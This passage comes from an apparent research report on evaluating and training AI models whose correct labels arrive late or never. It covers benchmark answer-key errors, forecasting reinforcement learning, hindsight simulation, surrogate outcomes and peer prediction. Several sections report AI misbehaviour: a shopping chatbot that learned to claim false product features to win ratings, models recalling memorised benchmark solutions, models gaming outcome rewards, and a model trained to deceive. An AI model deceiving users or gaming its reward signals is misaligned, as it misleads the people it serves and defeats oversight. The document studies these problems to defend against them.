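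Go programs have a far better record against human experts, but they can still fail badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well in the usual sense. Human experts could learn the method and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

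The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Wang and colleagues then tested versions of KataGo that had been trained to defend against it and found that the core weakness persisted.

The disagreement formula doesn't help against an opponent like this, because it averages over the questions that happen to come up. A program might be right in 99% of its disagreements with experts during ordinary games, but if an opponent can steer play into the other 1%, the program will be wrong nearly every time. Ordinary games may never expose such a weakness, so someone has to look for it deliberately.

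### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key records experts' earlier conclusions, which can be wrong, like the laboratory structures that AlphaFold helped to correct. A key that is good enough for weak models can be a poor guide to the errors of strong ones, because as models improve, the key is at fault in a larger share of disagreements. If the key to a set of yes-or-no questions is wrong on 5% of them, and a model is wrong on 20%, independently of the key's errors, the key is at fault in 17% of their disagreements. If a later model is wrong on only 2%, again independently, the key is at fault in 72%.

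FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, turned out to contain many errors. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reported a grading error in one problem. After correcting it, Epoch credited five model configurations with the right answer. Epoch also found that it had misstated one of its public problems and that several models had correctly answered the problem as written.

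In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a wider, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but said it would complete a human review before releasing new scores. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the corrected set of 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

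Because the review covered the whole benchmark, 42% is a reasonable estimate of the share of its problems that contain errors, although the true figure would be higher if the AI and the human reviewers both missed some. The 42% isn't the share of problems on which models were right and the experts wrong, because a model can also answer incorrectly when the official answer is wrong, and some corrections may have changed only the wording.

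OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model solves a problem if its code passes tests it can't see. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of those 138 problems.

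In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected working solutions. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three, so models that fixed the described fault still failed.

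OpenAI audited only problems that o3 did not solve reliably, so the 59.4% does not apply to the full set of 500. It represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The rate is probably much lower among the problems that o3 solved reliably, since a test that rejects correct solutions makes a problem hard to solve. But tests that accept incorrect code would mostly be found among the problems that o3 seemed to solve, which OpenAI did not audit. Auditing only a model's failures can show that its score should be higher, but is unlikely to show that it should be lower.

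A high score on problems with faulty answer keys suggests that a model remembers the answers rather than that it is skilled. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced the parameter. OpenAI concluded that the models it examined had seen at least some of the problems and solutions during training.

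OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI says a pipeline flagged likely flaws by examining models' attempts and the records of their failures. This method probably finds unfair failures more easily than undeserved passes. Checking a random sample of passes as well would correct the imbalance.

### Counting every disagreement

Accounts of an AI system turning out to be right usually start from cases whose outcome is already known. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who had since developed interval cancer. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, did the same for 119 women. When radiologists reviewed those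 119 cases, they judged that 37 cancers had possibly been missed and found nothing suspicious in the other 82 mammograms. Such studies can show whether the earlier mammograms contained detectable signs of cancer, but not how many healthy women the AI would have flagged, because every woman in them had cancer.

An AI can flag many of the cancers that radiologists missed and still be wrong in most of the cases where it disagreed with them. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the AI had given its highest score to 44.5% of the mammograms that preceded an interval cancer. Suppose it gives that score to one woman in ten, and that 1.76 women per 1,000 develop an interval cancer, as in the standard group of the MASAI trial. Among 100,000 women, there would be 10,000 top scores and 176 interval cancers, about 78 of which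 had a top score. The AI would also have raised more than 9,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the women with top scores whom the radiologists cleared would have a missed cancer.

People can also change the test after seeing the result. If researchers first count an ejection fraction of 35% or less as a weak heart and later decide that anything below 50% counts, many of the ECG network's false alarms become correct. There may be good medical reasons for the higher cut-off, but someone defending the AI could choose it only because it makes the AI look more accurate. Predictions without a deadline have a similar problem, because a warning that a patient's heart will eventually weaken cannot be proved wrong while the patient is alive.

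A fair study would therefore record every disagreement when it happens, with the AI and the expert each giving an answer before seeing the other's. The researchers would decide beforehand what outcome settles a case, how long to wait for it, and who judges it. Ideally the judges would not know which side gave which answer. The researchers would follow every case to the deadline, including those that might otherwise be forgotten after the expert overruled the AI.

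*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's score. If the score exceeded a threshold set in advance, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had found anything suspicious, so staff could not pick out only the AI warnings they already found plausible.

The ScreenTrustMRI trial tests one kind of disagreement even more directly. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how researchers invited women whom radiologists had cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, then randomly assigned participants to an MRI scan or no scan. The main outcome is advanced breast cancer within 27 months, defined by when doctors found the cancer, its size and whether it had spread to the lymph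 nodes.

Acting on a warning can change the outcome that would have shown whether the warning was right. If doctors treat a patient early because of a sepsis alarm, and sepsis never develops, the alarm may look false even though it led to treatment that saved the patient's life. Random assignment also solves this problem, which record-keeping can't. In ScreenTrustMRI, the women without a scan show how often cancer appears when nobody acts on the AI's score, and comparing the groups shows whether acting on it helps. The trial doesn't include women whom the radiologists suspected of having cancer but the AI would have cleared, so it can't show whether the AI or the radiologists are more accurate overall.

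If an AI is truly right in 63% of its disagreements with experts, researchers need about 114 settled disagreements to have an 80% chance of showing that it does better than a coin toss. If the AI and the experts disagree on 7.7% of questions, researchers need about 1,500 questions to find that many disagreements. They also need to settle nearly all of them, because a success rate based only on the settled cases can be misleading.

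Even a complete log of disagreements leaves out the questions on which the AI and the experts make the same mistake. These shared mistakes may become more common if experts learn to follow the AI, as NHC forecasters may have begun to do. Researchers can look for them by also establishing the correct answers to a random sample of questions on which the AI and the experts agreed.

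## Can a model be corrected by labels that arrive late?

Once forecasts or disagreements have been settled, a developer can train the model on the outcomes to try to improve its later outputs. Most research on this uses forecasting, because events supply thousands of labels without anyone paying an expert.

### Training on resolved events

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, to forecast events from the news. For each training question, they picked a date and showed the model only articles published by then. The model reasoned in writing about whether a later event would happen, then gave a probability. It answered each question four times, and its answers varied because language models choose their words partly at random.

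A second model with access to later news then checked whether the event had happened. It never saw the forecasts, so the model in training could not influence it. A forecast of probability p received a reward of ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not. With this logarithmic score, as with the Brier score, a forecaster does best on average by stating its true belief, but the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

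The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared the four answers by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward. This makes reasoning more likely if it led to an above-average reward and less likely if it led to a below-average one. Suppose the four answers are 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and the true chance, which nobody knows, is 60%.

| Answer | Reward relative to the group if the event happens | If it does not | Average over many such questions |
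|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.55 | +0.54 | −0.11 |
| 50% | −0.04 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| 60% | +0.15 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| 80% | +0.43 | −0.72 | −0.03 |

Training on any single question pushes the model towards a wrong answer, either 80% if the event happens or 30% if it does not. Training favours the correct answer only over many questions.

Turtel and colleagues trained the model on 5,120 questions, with forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025 and horizons of days to several weeks. They tested it on forecasts dated from February 2025, including forecasts on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. Calibration error in the table below is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, after sorting the forecasts into ten groups by probability.

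| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | −0.721 |
| Median of seven answers from the same model | 0.239 | 0.229 | −0.700 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 | −0.683 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | −0.574 |

The trained model appears to be Foresight-32B, which later did well on a live sports leaderboard. Its improvement over the untrained model is large, but the untrained model forecast very poorly. Predicting 50% every time would have almost matched the untrained model's Brier score and slightly beaten its log score, with a log score of −0.693.

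Some of the gain could therefore come from learning to be less confident, or from learning how often such questions resolve yes. If 23% of the Metaculus questions resolved yes, a forecaster who always said 23% would score about 0.18, the same as the trained model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding only outcomes can encourage models to report base rates in this way. It recommends comparing such training with a simple calibrator, which adjusts a model's stated probabilities without changing the model. Turtel and colleagues compared their model with a larger model and with repeated prompting, but not with a calibrator.

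All the training events had also resolved before training began. The study therefore tests whether a model can learn from outcomes, but not whether a developer can keep a model up to date while waiting for them. The researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generated the training data, so they have an interest in the result. They have published the data and the trained model, so others can check the result.

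### How much does the noise matter?

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how well a model can learn from noisy outcomes when the right probability is known. He took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained three versions of a small model. The first was rewarded for getting close to the correct answer. For the second, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance and drew a random outcome, so a problem with the answer 40 had a 40% chance of being labelled 100 and was otherwise labelled 0. The third was rewarded only for using the right format.

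Levy ran the random version twice with different draws. One run came closer to the model trained on correct answers, and the other came closer to the model that had learned only the format. This shows that chance differences in the labels can determine whether a small training run works, though two runs are too few to show how often such training fails.

To avoid this noise, Levy trained on current prices from Polymarket, a prediction market, instead of outcomes. A price of 17 cents for a one-in-six event is a much better label than a yes or a no, and it requires no waiting. After training on 512 heavily traded questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched market prices more closely than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But this method rewards and measures agreement with the market, so it can't show that the model forecasts events better than the market does. Metaculus's prompt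 for GPT-4.1 matched community forecasts better and then did worse in a live tournament, so closer agreement may not mean better forecasts. Most unsupervisable inputs also have no market price.

The training method can also make the noise more harmful. The original version of GRPO divides each relative reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example above, this changes the average for the 80% answer from −0.03 to +0.11, so training would encourage an overconfident forecast. The rewards vary less when the event happens, so dividing by their standard deviation inflates the relative rewards more in that case. *AlphaBet* (2026) analyses this effect for questions with several possible answers and finds that it makes probability forecasts worse but leaves accuracy largely unchanged, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could miss the damage. Turtel and colleagues left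 out the division.

### Fifty thousand questions from the news

Yes-or-no questions produce especially noisy labels because bad reasoning still has a good chance of reaching the right answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained mainly on questions with short free-form answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date, because lucky guesses are much less likely on them.

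Chandak and colleagues had a language model write about 745,000 questions from 248,321 news articles, and a second model removed those that were ambiguous, were not about the future or did not follow from the article. After further filtering, 52,183 questions remained. Unlike Turtel and colleagues, who generated each question using only information from before the forecast date, they started from articles that reported the outcome, which makes it easier for a question to give away its answer. More than 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer outright, although they had told the model not to include it. Rewriting fixed about 90% of these, and a search for the answer's exact words caught the rest.

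The researchers kept later information out of the background material by using a fixed archive of news instead of a search engine, and by giving the model only articles published at least a month before the question resolved. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

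Some outcomes of the training questions may already have been in Qwen3's pretraining data, because the model has no official knowledge cutoff and the questions covered events from January 2024 to April 2025. Training on those questions could have taught it to recall outcomes instead of forecasting them. This overlap can't have inflated the test scores, because the test events happened after the model's release.

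The reward also needed adjusting. The model gives one answer and a probability q that the answer is right. A Brier-style reward gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. On a hard question where the best guess has a 5% chance of being right, the highest average reward is 0.0025, so the reward barely encourages guessing. A model trained with this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for each correct answer, which reduced this to about 4%. The extra point does not depend on q, so the model still does best by stating its true confidence.

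The resulting model has only 8 billion parameters, but it had a better Brier-style score than GPT-OSS-120B on 302 test questions from news outlets that were not in the training set. It was also more accurate than Qwen3-235B, but slightly less accurate than some other large models.

The model's calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (a broad exam). Training on outcomes had apparently taught the model something general about when it is likely to be wrong. But all three tests have answer keys, so they can't show whether the improvement extends to tasks whose correct answers never become known. Even within forecasting, the model did not improve on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus when it was trained on free-form questions alone. The researchers added 2,000 of those yes-or-no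 questions to the final training set.

### Waiting for real outcomes

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on events that had not yet happened. At 20:00 each day, three small open models searched the web and forecast 500 events due to resolve the next day. The system stored every search and forecast. At 20:30 the following day, it looked up the outcomes, filled in the rewards and updated the models. Over eight days, the models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved.

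Even with such short questions, the system found no usable answer at the scheduled hour for an average of 35.65% of them over five days. Some websites were slow to publish results, and some events were postponed or cancelled. Han and colleagues discarded these questions, although some answers would have appeared within days. If cancelled events are dropped from the training data more often than others, the model may learn too little about how often planned events are cancelled. The web searches could also return odds from prediction markets, so part of the improvement may come from learning to look up the odds.

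GRPO works best when the answers it rewards come from the current version of the model, so long delays cause a problem that a one-day delay avoids. If a developer updates the model daily and outcomes take three months, each label applies to reasoning from a version about 90 updates old. The current version may no longer make the same mistakes, and it may make new ones that no outcome has yet exposed. Meanwhile it keeps making decisions, some of which may do harm that retraining cannot undo.

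### A few expert labels or many cheap ones?

When events don't supply the labels, a developer with a fixed budget can buy a few reliable labels from experts or many unreliable ones from cheaper sources. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) measured this trade-off on the kind of yes-or-no language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used to study weak-to-strong generalization. Mallen and Belrose set notional prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a label from a small, weak model, though real expert labels for hard tasks cost far more than a dollar. They trained a larger model, Llama 3 8B, first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones.

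| Budget | Best share of labels to buy from the weak model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | All | 60% |
| $65 | All | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | None | 87% |

Buying only weak labels was best on a very small budget, because the model could not learn the task from a handful of correct ones, and buying only correct labels was best on a large budget. In between, a mixture beat either kind alone. At $257, the best mixture had roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, so about half the money went on each. Once the model had enough weak labels, more of them added little, and training on correct labels could then fix some of the errors it had learned from the weak ones.

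When the researchers bought correct labels from experts for the cases on which the partly trained model was least certain, accuracy at $257 rose from 77% to 79%, a gain within the margin of error. Choosing cases this way adds a delay, because the experts can't start until the first stage of training has finished. The confidence term that had helped Burns and colleagues' GPT-4 brought no clear benefit here.

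The models in this study are now old, and the budgets at which one strategy overtakes another have probably changed. Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU exam questions, 256 correct labels were enough to elicit most of what Llama 3 70B knew, but even 1,024 were not reliably enough for the 8B version. GPT-4o mini reached 92% after training on only ten. If this pattern has continued, a small expert audit could now be enough to get a model to report what it knows, though it would not help if the model doesn't know the answer. Mallen and Belrose did not test whether any mixture of labels can produce accuracy above 99%, which matters most when failures are rare but serious.

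Forecasting involves a similar trade-off between outcomes, which are reliable labels but slow to arrive, and another model's opinions, which are quicker and easier to get but less reliable. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster solely on a model judge's opinions and used outcomes only to test it.

### Showing raters the consequences

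Immediate ratings of advice can also be misleading. A shopper may be delighted with a chatbot's recommendation and regret the purchase a week later. If training rewards the shopper's first impression, the chatbot can get more reward by raising expectations than by giving good advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *RLHS* with *hindsight simulation*, which shows raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they judge it.

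In their main experiment, a chatbot advised customers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see each product's features but the customer could not, so a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, had to ask the chatbot. A customer who bought an unsuitable product got a utility of −1, and one who bought nothing got 0. For a suitable purchase, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when a $400 television would have been suitable got 0.8.

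Another language model played both the customer and the rater. When it rated the chatbot right after the conversation, its satisfaction ratings rose during training while the customer's utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the rater was shown whether the purchase met the customer's needs before giving a rating, both satisfaction and utility rose.

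Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways, in simulated shopping tasks.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the choice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the choice | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two chatbots barely differed, so those ratings gave no reason to prefer the honest one. On separate tests that did not involve shopping, the chatbot trained with hindsight made up fewer facts and flattered users slightly less than the original model, while the one trained on immediate ratings did both slightly more.

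Hindsight simulation avoids the wait for real consequences but depends on the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulator can prevent deception, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by inspiring false hope. This is a good argument as long as the simulator ignores the chatbot's claims. But if the simulator is wrong about the world, the chatbot will still learn the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a drug works, training will reward the chatbot for sincerely recommending it.

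The shopping experiment did not expose this weakness much, because working out whether a television had 8K resolution required only a list of its features. Nobody has a similar list of consequences for an unsupervisable input, such as a proposal for a new economic policy. Hindsight simulation is therefore most promising where people could predict an answer's consequences fairly well but tend not to think about them when rating it.

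### Which step was wrong?

A late label usually applies to a whole piece of work. An AI agent might search for articles, discard some, run calculations and write a forecast, then receive a single score weeks later. Turtel and colleagues applied each reward to every word of the model's reasoning, so if the forecast did well, training reinforced the useless steps along with the useful ones.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of a mistake that ruins the result. About 64% of attempts fail, and a failed attempt contains about 1.6 mistakes on average. Training on the failure discourages more than 18 good steps along with the bad ones. Over many attempts the good steps also appear in successes, so training can separate their effects, but this takes far more labels than training on each step directly would.

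Outcome rewards can change how an agent gathers evidence as well as the probability it gives at the end. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and let it run its own searches during training. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt.

Chai and colleagues instead divided each attempt into segments and scored each one. The agent ended each segment by writing down its evidence and current probability. Without knowing the outcome, a model judge rated the segment's searches, use of evidence, reasoning, probabilities and record-keeping. A segment with a fabricated fact or similarly serious error scored −1, however good the rest was. The researchers prove that if each score equals the expected final reward at that point, the scores push training in the same average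 direction as final rewards, with less noise. Researchers can check whether a judge's scores meet this condition only by using resolved cases.

With the PPO training algorithm, scoring segments lowered the model's Brier score on 229 ForecastBench questions from 0.192 to 0.151. When the judge gave a single score for each whole attempt, PPO lowered the Brier score only from 0.198 to 0.197. But the two models started from different scores, and with another algorithm, GRPO, the final scores were almost the same, 0.176 with segments and 0.179 without. The evidence for scoring segments is promising but limited. The method also requires a judge that can recognise a bad segment, which may be impossible on inputs that nobody can supervise.

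### Bad luck or bad judgment?

Chai and colleagues also examined 150 attempts by advanced AI agents at 30 live Polymarket questions. The agents picked the correct outcome about as often when their reasoning contained errors as when it didn't. This evidence is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that outcomes can't reveal errors in reasoning. Thirty questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the researchers counted only whether the agent favoured the right outcome, not how accurate its probability was.

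A single failed forecast is stronger evidence against a model when the forecast was more confident. Suppose a model's stated probability is equally likely to be correct or worthless, and that if it is worthless, the event's true chance is 50%. If the forecast was 70% and the event did not happen, the odds that the forecast was worthless rise only to 5 to 3. If the forecast was 99%, they rise to 50 to 1.

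It takes about 170 resolved forecasts to tell whether events that a model gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time or only 60%, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Someone judging a single research strategy or a once-in-a-decade policy decision will never have that many.

Showing raters the real consequences can make this worse. Luck played no part in Liang and colleagues' shopping task, because a television either had the required feature or did not. But an investor who follows sound advice may still lose money, and a rater who sees the loss may blame the adviser. Training on such ratings could teach a model to avoid any advice that might visibly fail, even when it is the best available. To keep the two kinds of evidence separate, one person could judge the reasoning without knowing the outcome while another records the outcome.

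### Inputs that never get a label

Training on late labels directly corrects a model only on the kinds of input that receive them, and each study leaves some out. Turtel and colleagues discarded events whose outcomes their second model could not determine confidently. Chandak and colleagues removed numeric answers and could ask only about things that newspapers report. In the human shopping study, people who bought nothing never learned whether one of the products would have suited them, so their later ratings could not reveal advice that had wrongly discouraged them from buying.

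A trained model may still improve on the missing cases. The three small models in Han and colleagues' study learned from yes-or-no questions and then got better at multiple-choice and numeric ones. But a model may also get worse on the missing cases if training rewards bold claims on questions that resolve quickly, because it may then make equally bold claims about long-term risks, where no outcome will arrive in time to correct it. Replacing a distant question with a chain of nearer ones can provide timely labels for some of these cases, but only if the nearer questions are informative about the distant one.

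Ordinary tests are unlikely to detect the damage, because the test questions usually come from the same source as the training questions and leave out the same cases. A developer could look for it by spending part of the expert budget on a random sample of inputs that would otherwise go unlabeled. Experts would need more time and money to determine the correct labels for those inputs, and where they can't, the developer has no direct way to tell whether training has helped or harmed.

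## What can be done when the answer is years away?

A forecast about the economy in 2036 will resolve eventually, but by then the model that made it will probably be long out of use. To train or judge such forecasts sooner, developers have to score them against a substitute that is available earlier and hope it gives the same verdict as the real outcome would.

### Forecasting the next forecast

A model may learn to write convincing three-month forecasts instead of accurate ones if training rewards accuracy only on questions that resolve within a month and rewards longer forecasts for looking convincing. In *Recursive forecasting*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Arun proposes replacing one long forecast with a chain of short ones.

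Arun's example is a presidential election on 7 November. On 7 October, the developer asks the model to predict who will win. On 7 September, the developer asks it to predict its October forecast. On 7 August, the developer asks it to predict its September answer. The table illustrates this with invented forecasts of one candidate's chances.

| Date | Forecast | Scored against | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
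| 7 August | 60% | September's forecast, 55% | 0.0025 |
| 7 September | 55% | October's forecast, 70% | 0.0225 |
| 7 October | 70% | The result, a win | 0.09 |

The August forecast gets its score after one month instead of three. In October, the model does best by giving the true chance of a win, because the election result decides its score. In September, it does best by giving the average forecast it expects to give in October, and the same reasoning applies in August. If it expects to forecast 50% or 70% next month with equal probability, its best forecast now is 60%.

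This closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning that updates an estimate using the next estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the current estimate, V(s′) is the next one, r is any reward received in between, γ is a discount on later rewards, and α sets the size of the update. In the election example, r is 0 and γ is 1, so with α at 0.1, September's 55% would move the August estimate from 60% to 59.5%.

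Temporal-difference learning is a way to make a model more capable, whereas Arun mainly wants a capable model to report what it can already predict. This might work before any training if the developer explains the scoring and the model expects the developer to follow through. Arun offers this as a proposal and reports no experiments.

The chain of forecasts also needs a true outcome at the end. Without one, the model could earn full reward for arbitrary forecasts as long as they agreed with each other. For a ten-year question, other questions that resolve in the meantime can test the model's one-month forecasts, but they can't show whether the whole chain is accurate over ten years.

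### How a small bias grows

A chain of forecasts can magnify a bias that would do little harm in a single forecast. Suppose the model has a slight pull towards optimism, so that it chooses its forecast p to maximise

−(p − m)² + bp

where m is the average value it expects the developer to score it against, and b is the strength of the pull. The best choice is p = m + b/2. With b at 0.04, each forecast is 0.02 too high.

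If the candidate's true chance is 60%, a direct forecast in August would be 62%. In the chain, the October forecast is 62%. The September model predicts that forecast with the same upward bias and gives 64%, and the August model gives 66%. Three steps have shifted the forecast by 0.06 instead of 0.02. Weekly steps would give 13 forecasts over the same period and a shift of 0.26, so a developer who shortens the steps to get labels sooner also increases the total bias. Arun notes that the shift grows linearly with the Brier score but exponentially with the logarithmic score. Some errors don't grow with the length of the chain. If the model isn't good at forecasting elections, that affects the October forecast, and the earlier ones inherit the error without adding to it.

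Arun replies that training penalises the visible error at each step. The September model forecast 64% and the October model forecast 62%, so training should push the September forecast down. This is fair, but the developer needs enough questions to separate a steady drift from ordinary news. If forecasts typically move by 10 percentage points in a month, the formula used earlier to compare forecasters gives (2.8 × 0.10 / 0.02)² = 196 questions to detect an average drift of two points. The last step is harder because its label is a yes-or-no outcome, which is much noisier. For events with a 60% chance, detecting the same bias takes about 4,700 questions. Training might therefore remove the drift between forecasts fairly quickly but leave a two-point bias in the October forecast. The August forecast would then have the same bias, but the chain would be no more biased than a direct forecast.

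### Early stand-ins for late outcomes

A developer can also look for early signs of the outcome in the world. In *The Surrogate Index*, the economists Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) developed a formal method of doing this to estimate the long-term effects of policies. The method combines two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who was treated and their early results. The second records early results and late outcomes for other people, but not who was treated. Researchers use the second dataset to work out how early results predict late outcomes, then apply that relationship to the early results from the experiment.

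Suppose an experiment finds that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older school records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra maths point and 1 percentage point higher for each extra reading point. Years before any of the pupils graduate, researchers can then estimate that smaller classes will raise the graduation rate by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

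The method assumes that the experiment is a fair comparison and that the people in the two datasets are alike. Its most demanding assumption is *surrogacy*, which means that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures. If smaller classes also teach children to persevere, and this helps them graduate without raising their test scores, the estimate will leave out that benefit. Researchers can't detect this from the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

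Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and predicted them using data from three other places. With six quarters of early results, their estimate came close to the programme's actual nine-year effect on employment. Its standard errors were 35% smaller than with the real outcomes, equivalent to having about 2.4 times as many participants. The early measures are more precise because they leave out later ups and downs unrelated to the programme. This is encouraging for similar programmes, but Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of cases in which early measures have matched late outcomes, because surrogacy is hard to defend from any single case.

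*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared estimates built from early measures with actual revenue over 18 months and found no detectable difference from the second month on. Choosing a policy by its effect on revenue in the first six months did not detectably beat the existing policy, so it matters how researchers combine early measures. Technology companies often use a cruder method, in which they multiply a short-run effect by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) found that practitioners also call this a "surrogate".

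Even when a change affects the late outcome only through the early measures, those measures can mislead if a hidden factor influences both them and the late outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change to an online service could then increase users' activity in the short run but cause more of them to leave in the long run. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

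### The CAST trial

Medicine has a deadly example of an early measure that improved while the outcome got worse. Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), these beats are a risk factor for sudden death, but nobody knew whether treating them with drugs reduced that risk. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by randomly assigning drugs or a placebo to patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, so by the early measure, the drugs worked in everyone who went on to take them.

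NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports a 2.5-fold increase in the risk of death (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

A surrogate index based on untreated patients would have predicted fewer deaths with the drugs, because patients with fewer extra beats were less likely to die. Collecting more of the same data would only have made the wrong prediction look more certain. The drugs must have harmed patients in some way that the count of extra beats did not capture. One suggestion, given in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017), is that the drugs slowed the heart's electrical signals and made it easier for dangerous circular rhythms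 to form.

An early measure that was reliable for older treatments can fail for a new one that has a side effect the older ones lacked. New AI training methods carry the same risk. In Arun's example, developers ask a model which technique for auditing AI systems will prove most effective, and they measure effectiveness by how well each technique catches faults that researchers deliberately trained into test models. The model does best by recommending the technique that will score highest on the test models, even if that technique would miss the faults that arise in real systems. Arun also warns against training another model to get good forecasts of this kind, because that model could learn to influence the measurement instead of the outcome.

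### Scoring answers against each other

If no outcome or early sign is available, developers can still compare several models' answers. Rewarding agreement would encourage models to give answers that are likely to be popular. *Peer prediction* instead rewards an answer for helping to predict the other answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used it to train and evaluate language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

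In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues explain it with a problem from the 1982 SAT, an American college entrance exam. Students had to find how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, but the obvious answer is 3, which the exam's writers also gave. Someone who knows this can easily guess that other people will say 3, while someone who says 3 is unlikely to guess that anyone will say 4. A person who can't solve the problem can use this difference to work out who knows more.

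For language models, a separate model called the expert estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another's. The second model's answer then scores

ln P(first answer, given the second) − ln P(first answer)

If seeing the second answer doubles the probability from 10% to 20%, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it halves the probability, the score is about −0.69.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high scores over answers with low ones. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, although it used no answer key and the expert had only 135 million parameters. The correlation between average scores and accuracy varied widely by subject: it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method seems to work best in subjects where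 developers can often check answers without it.

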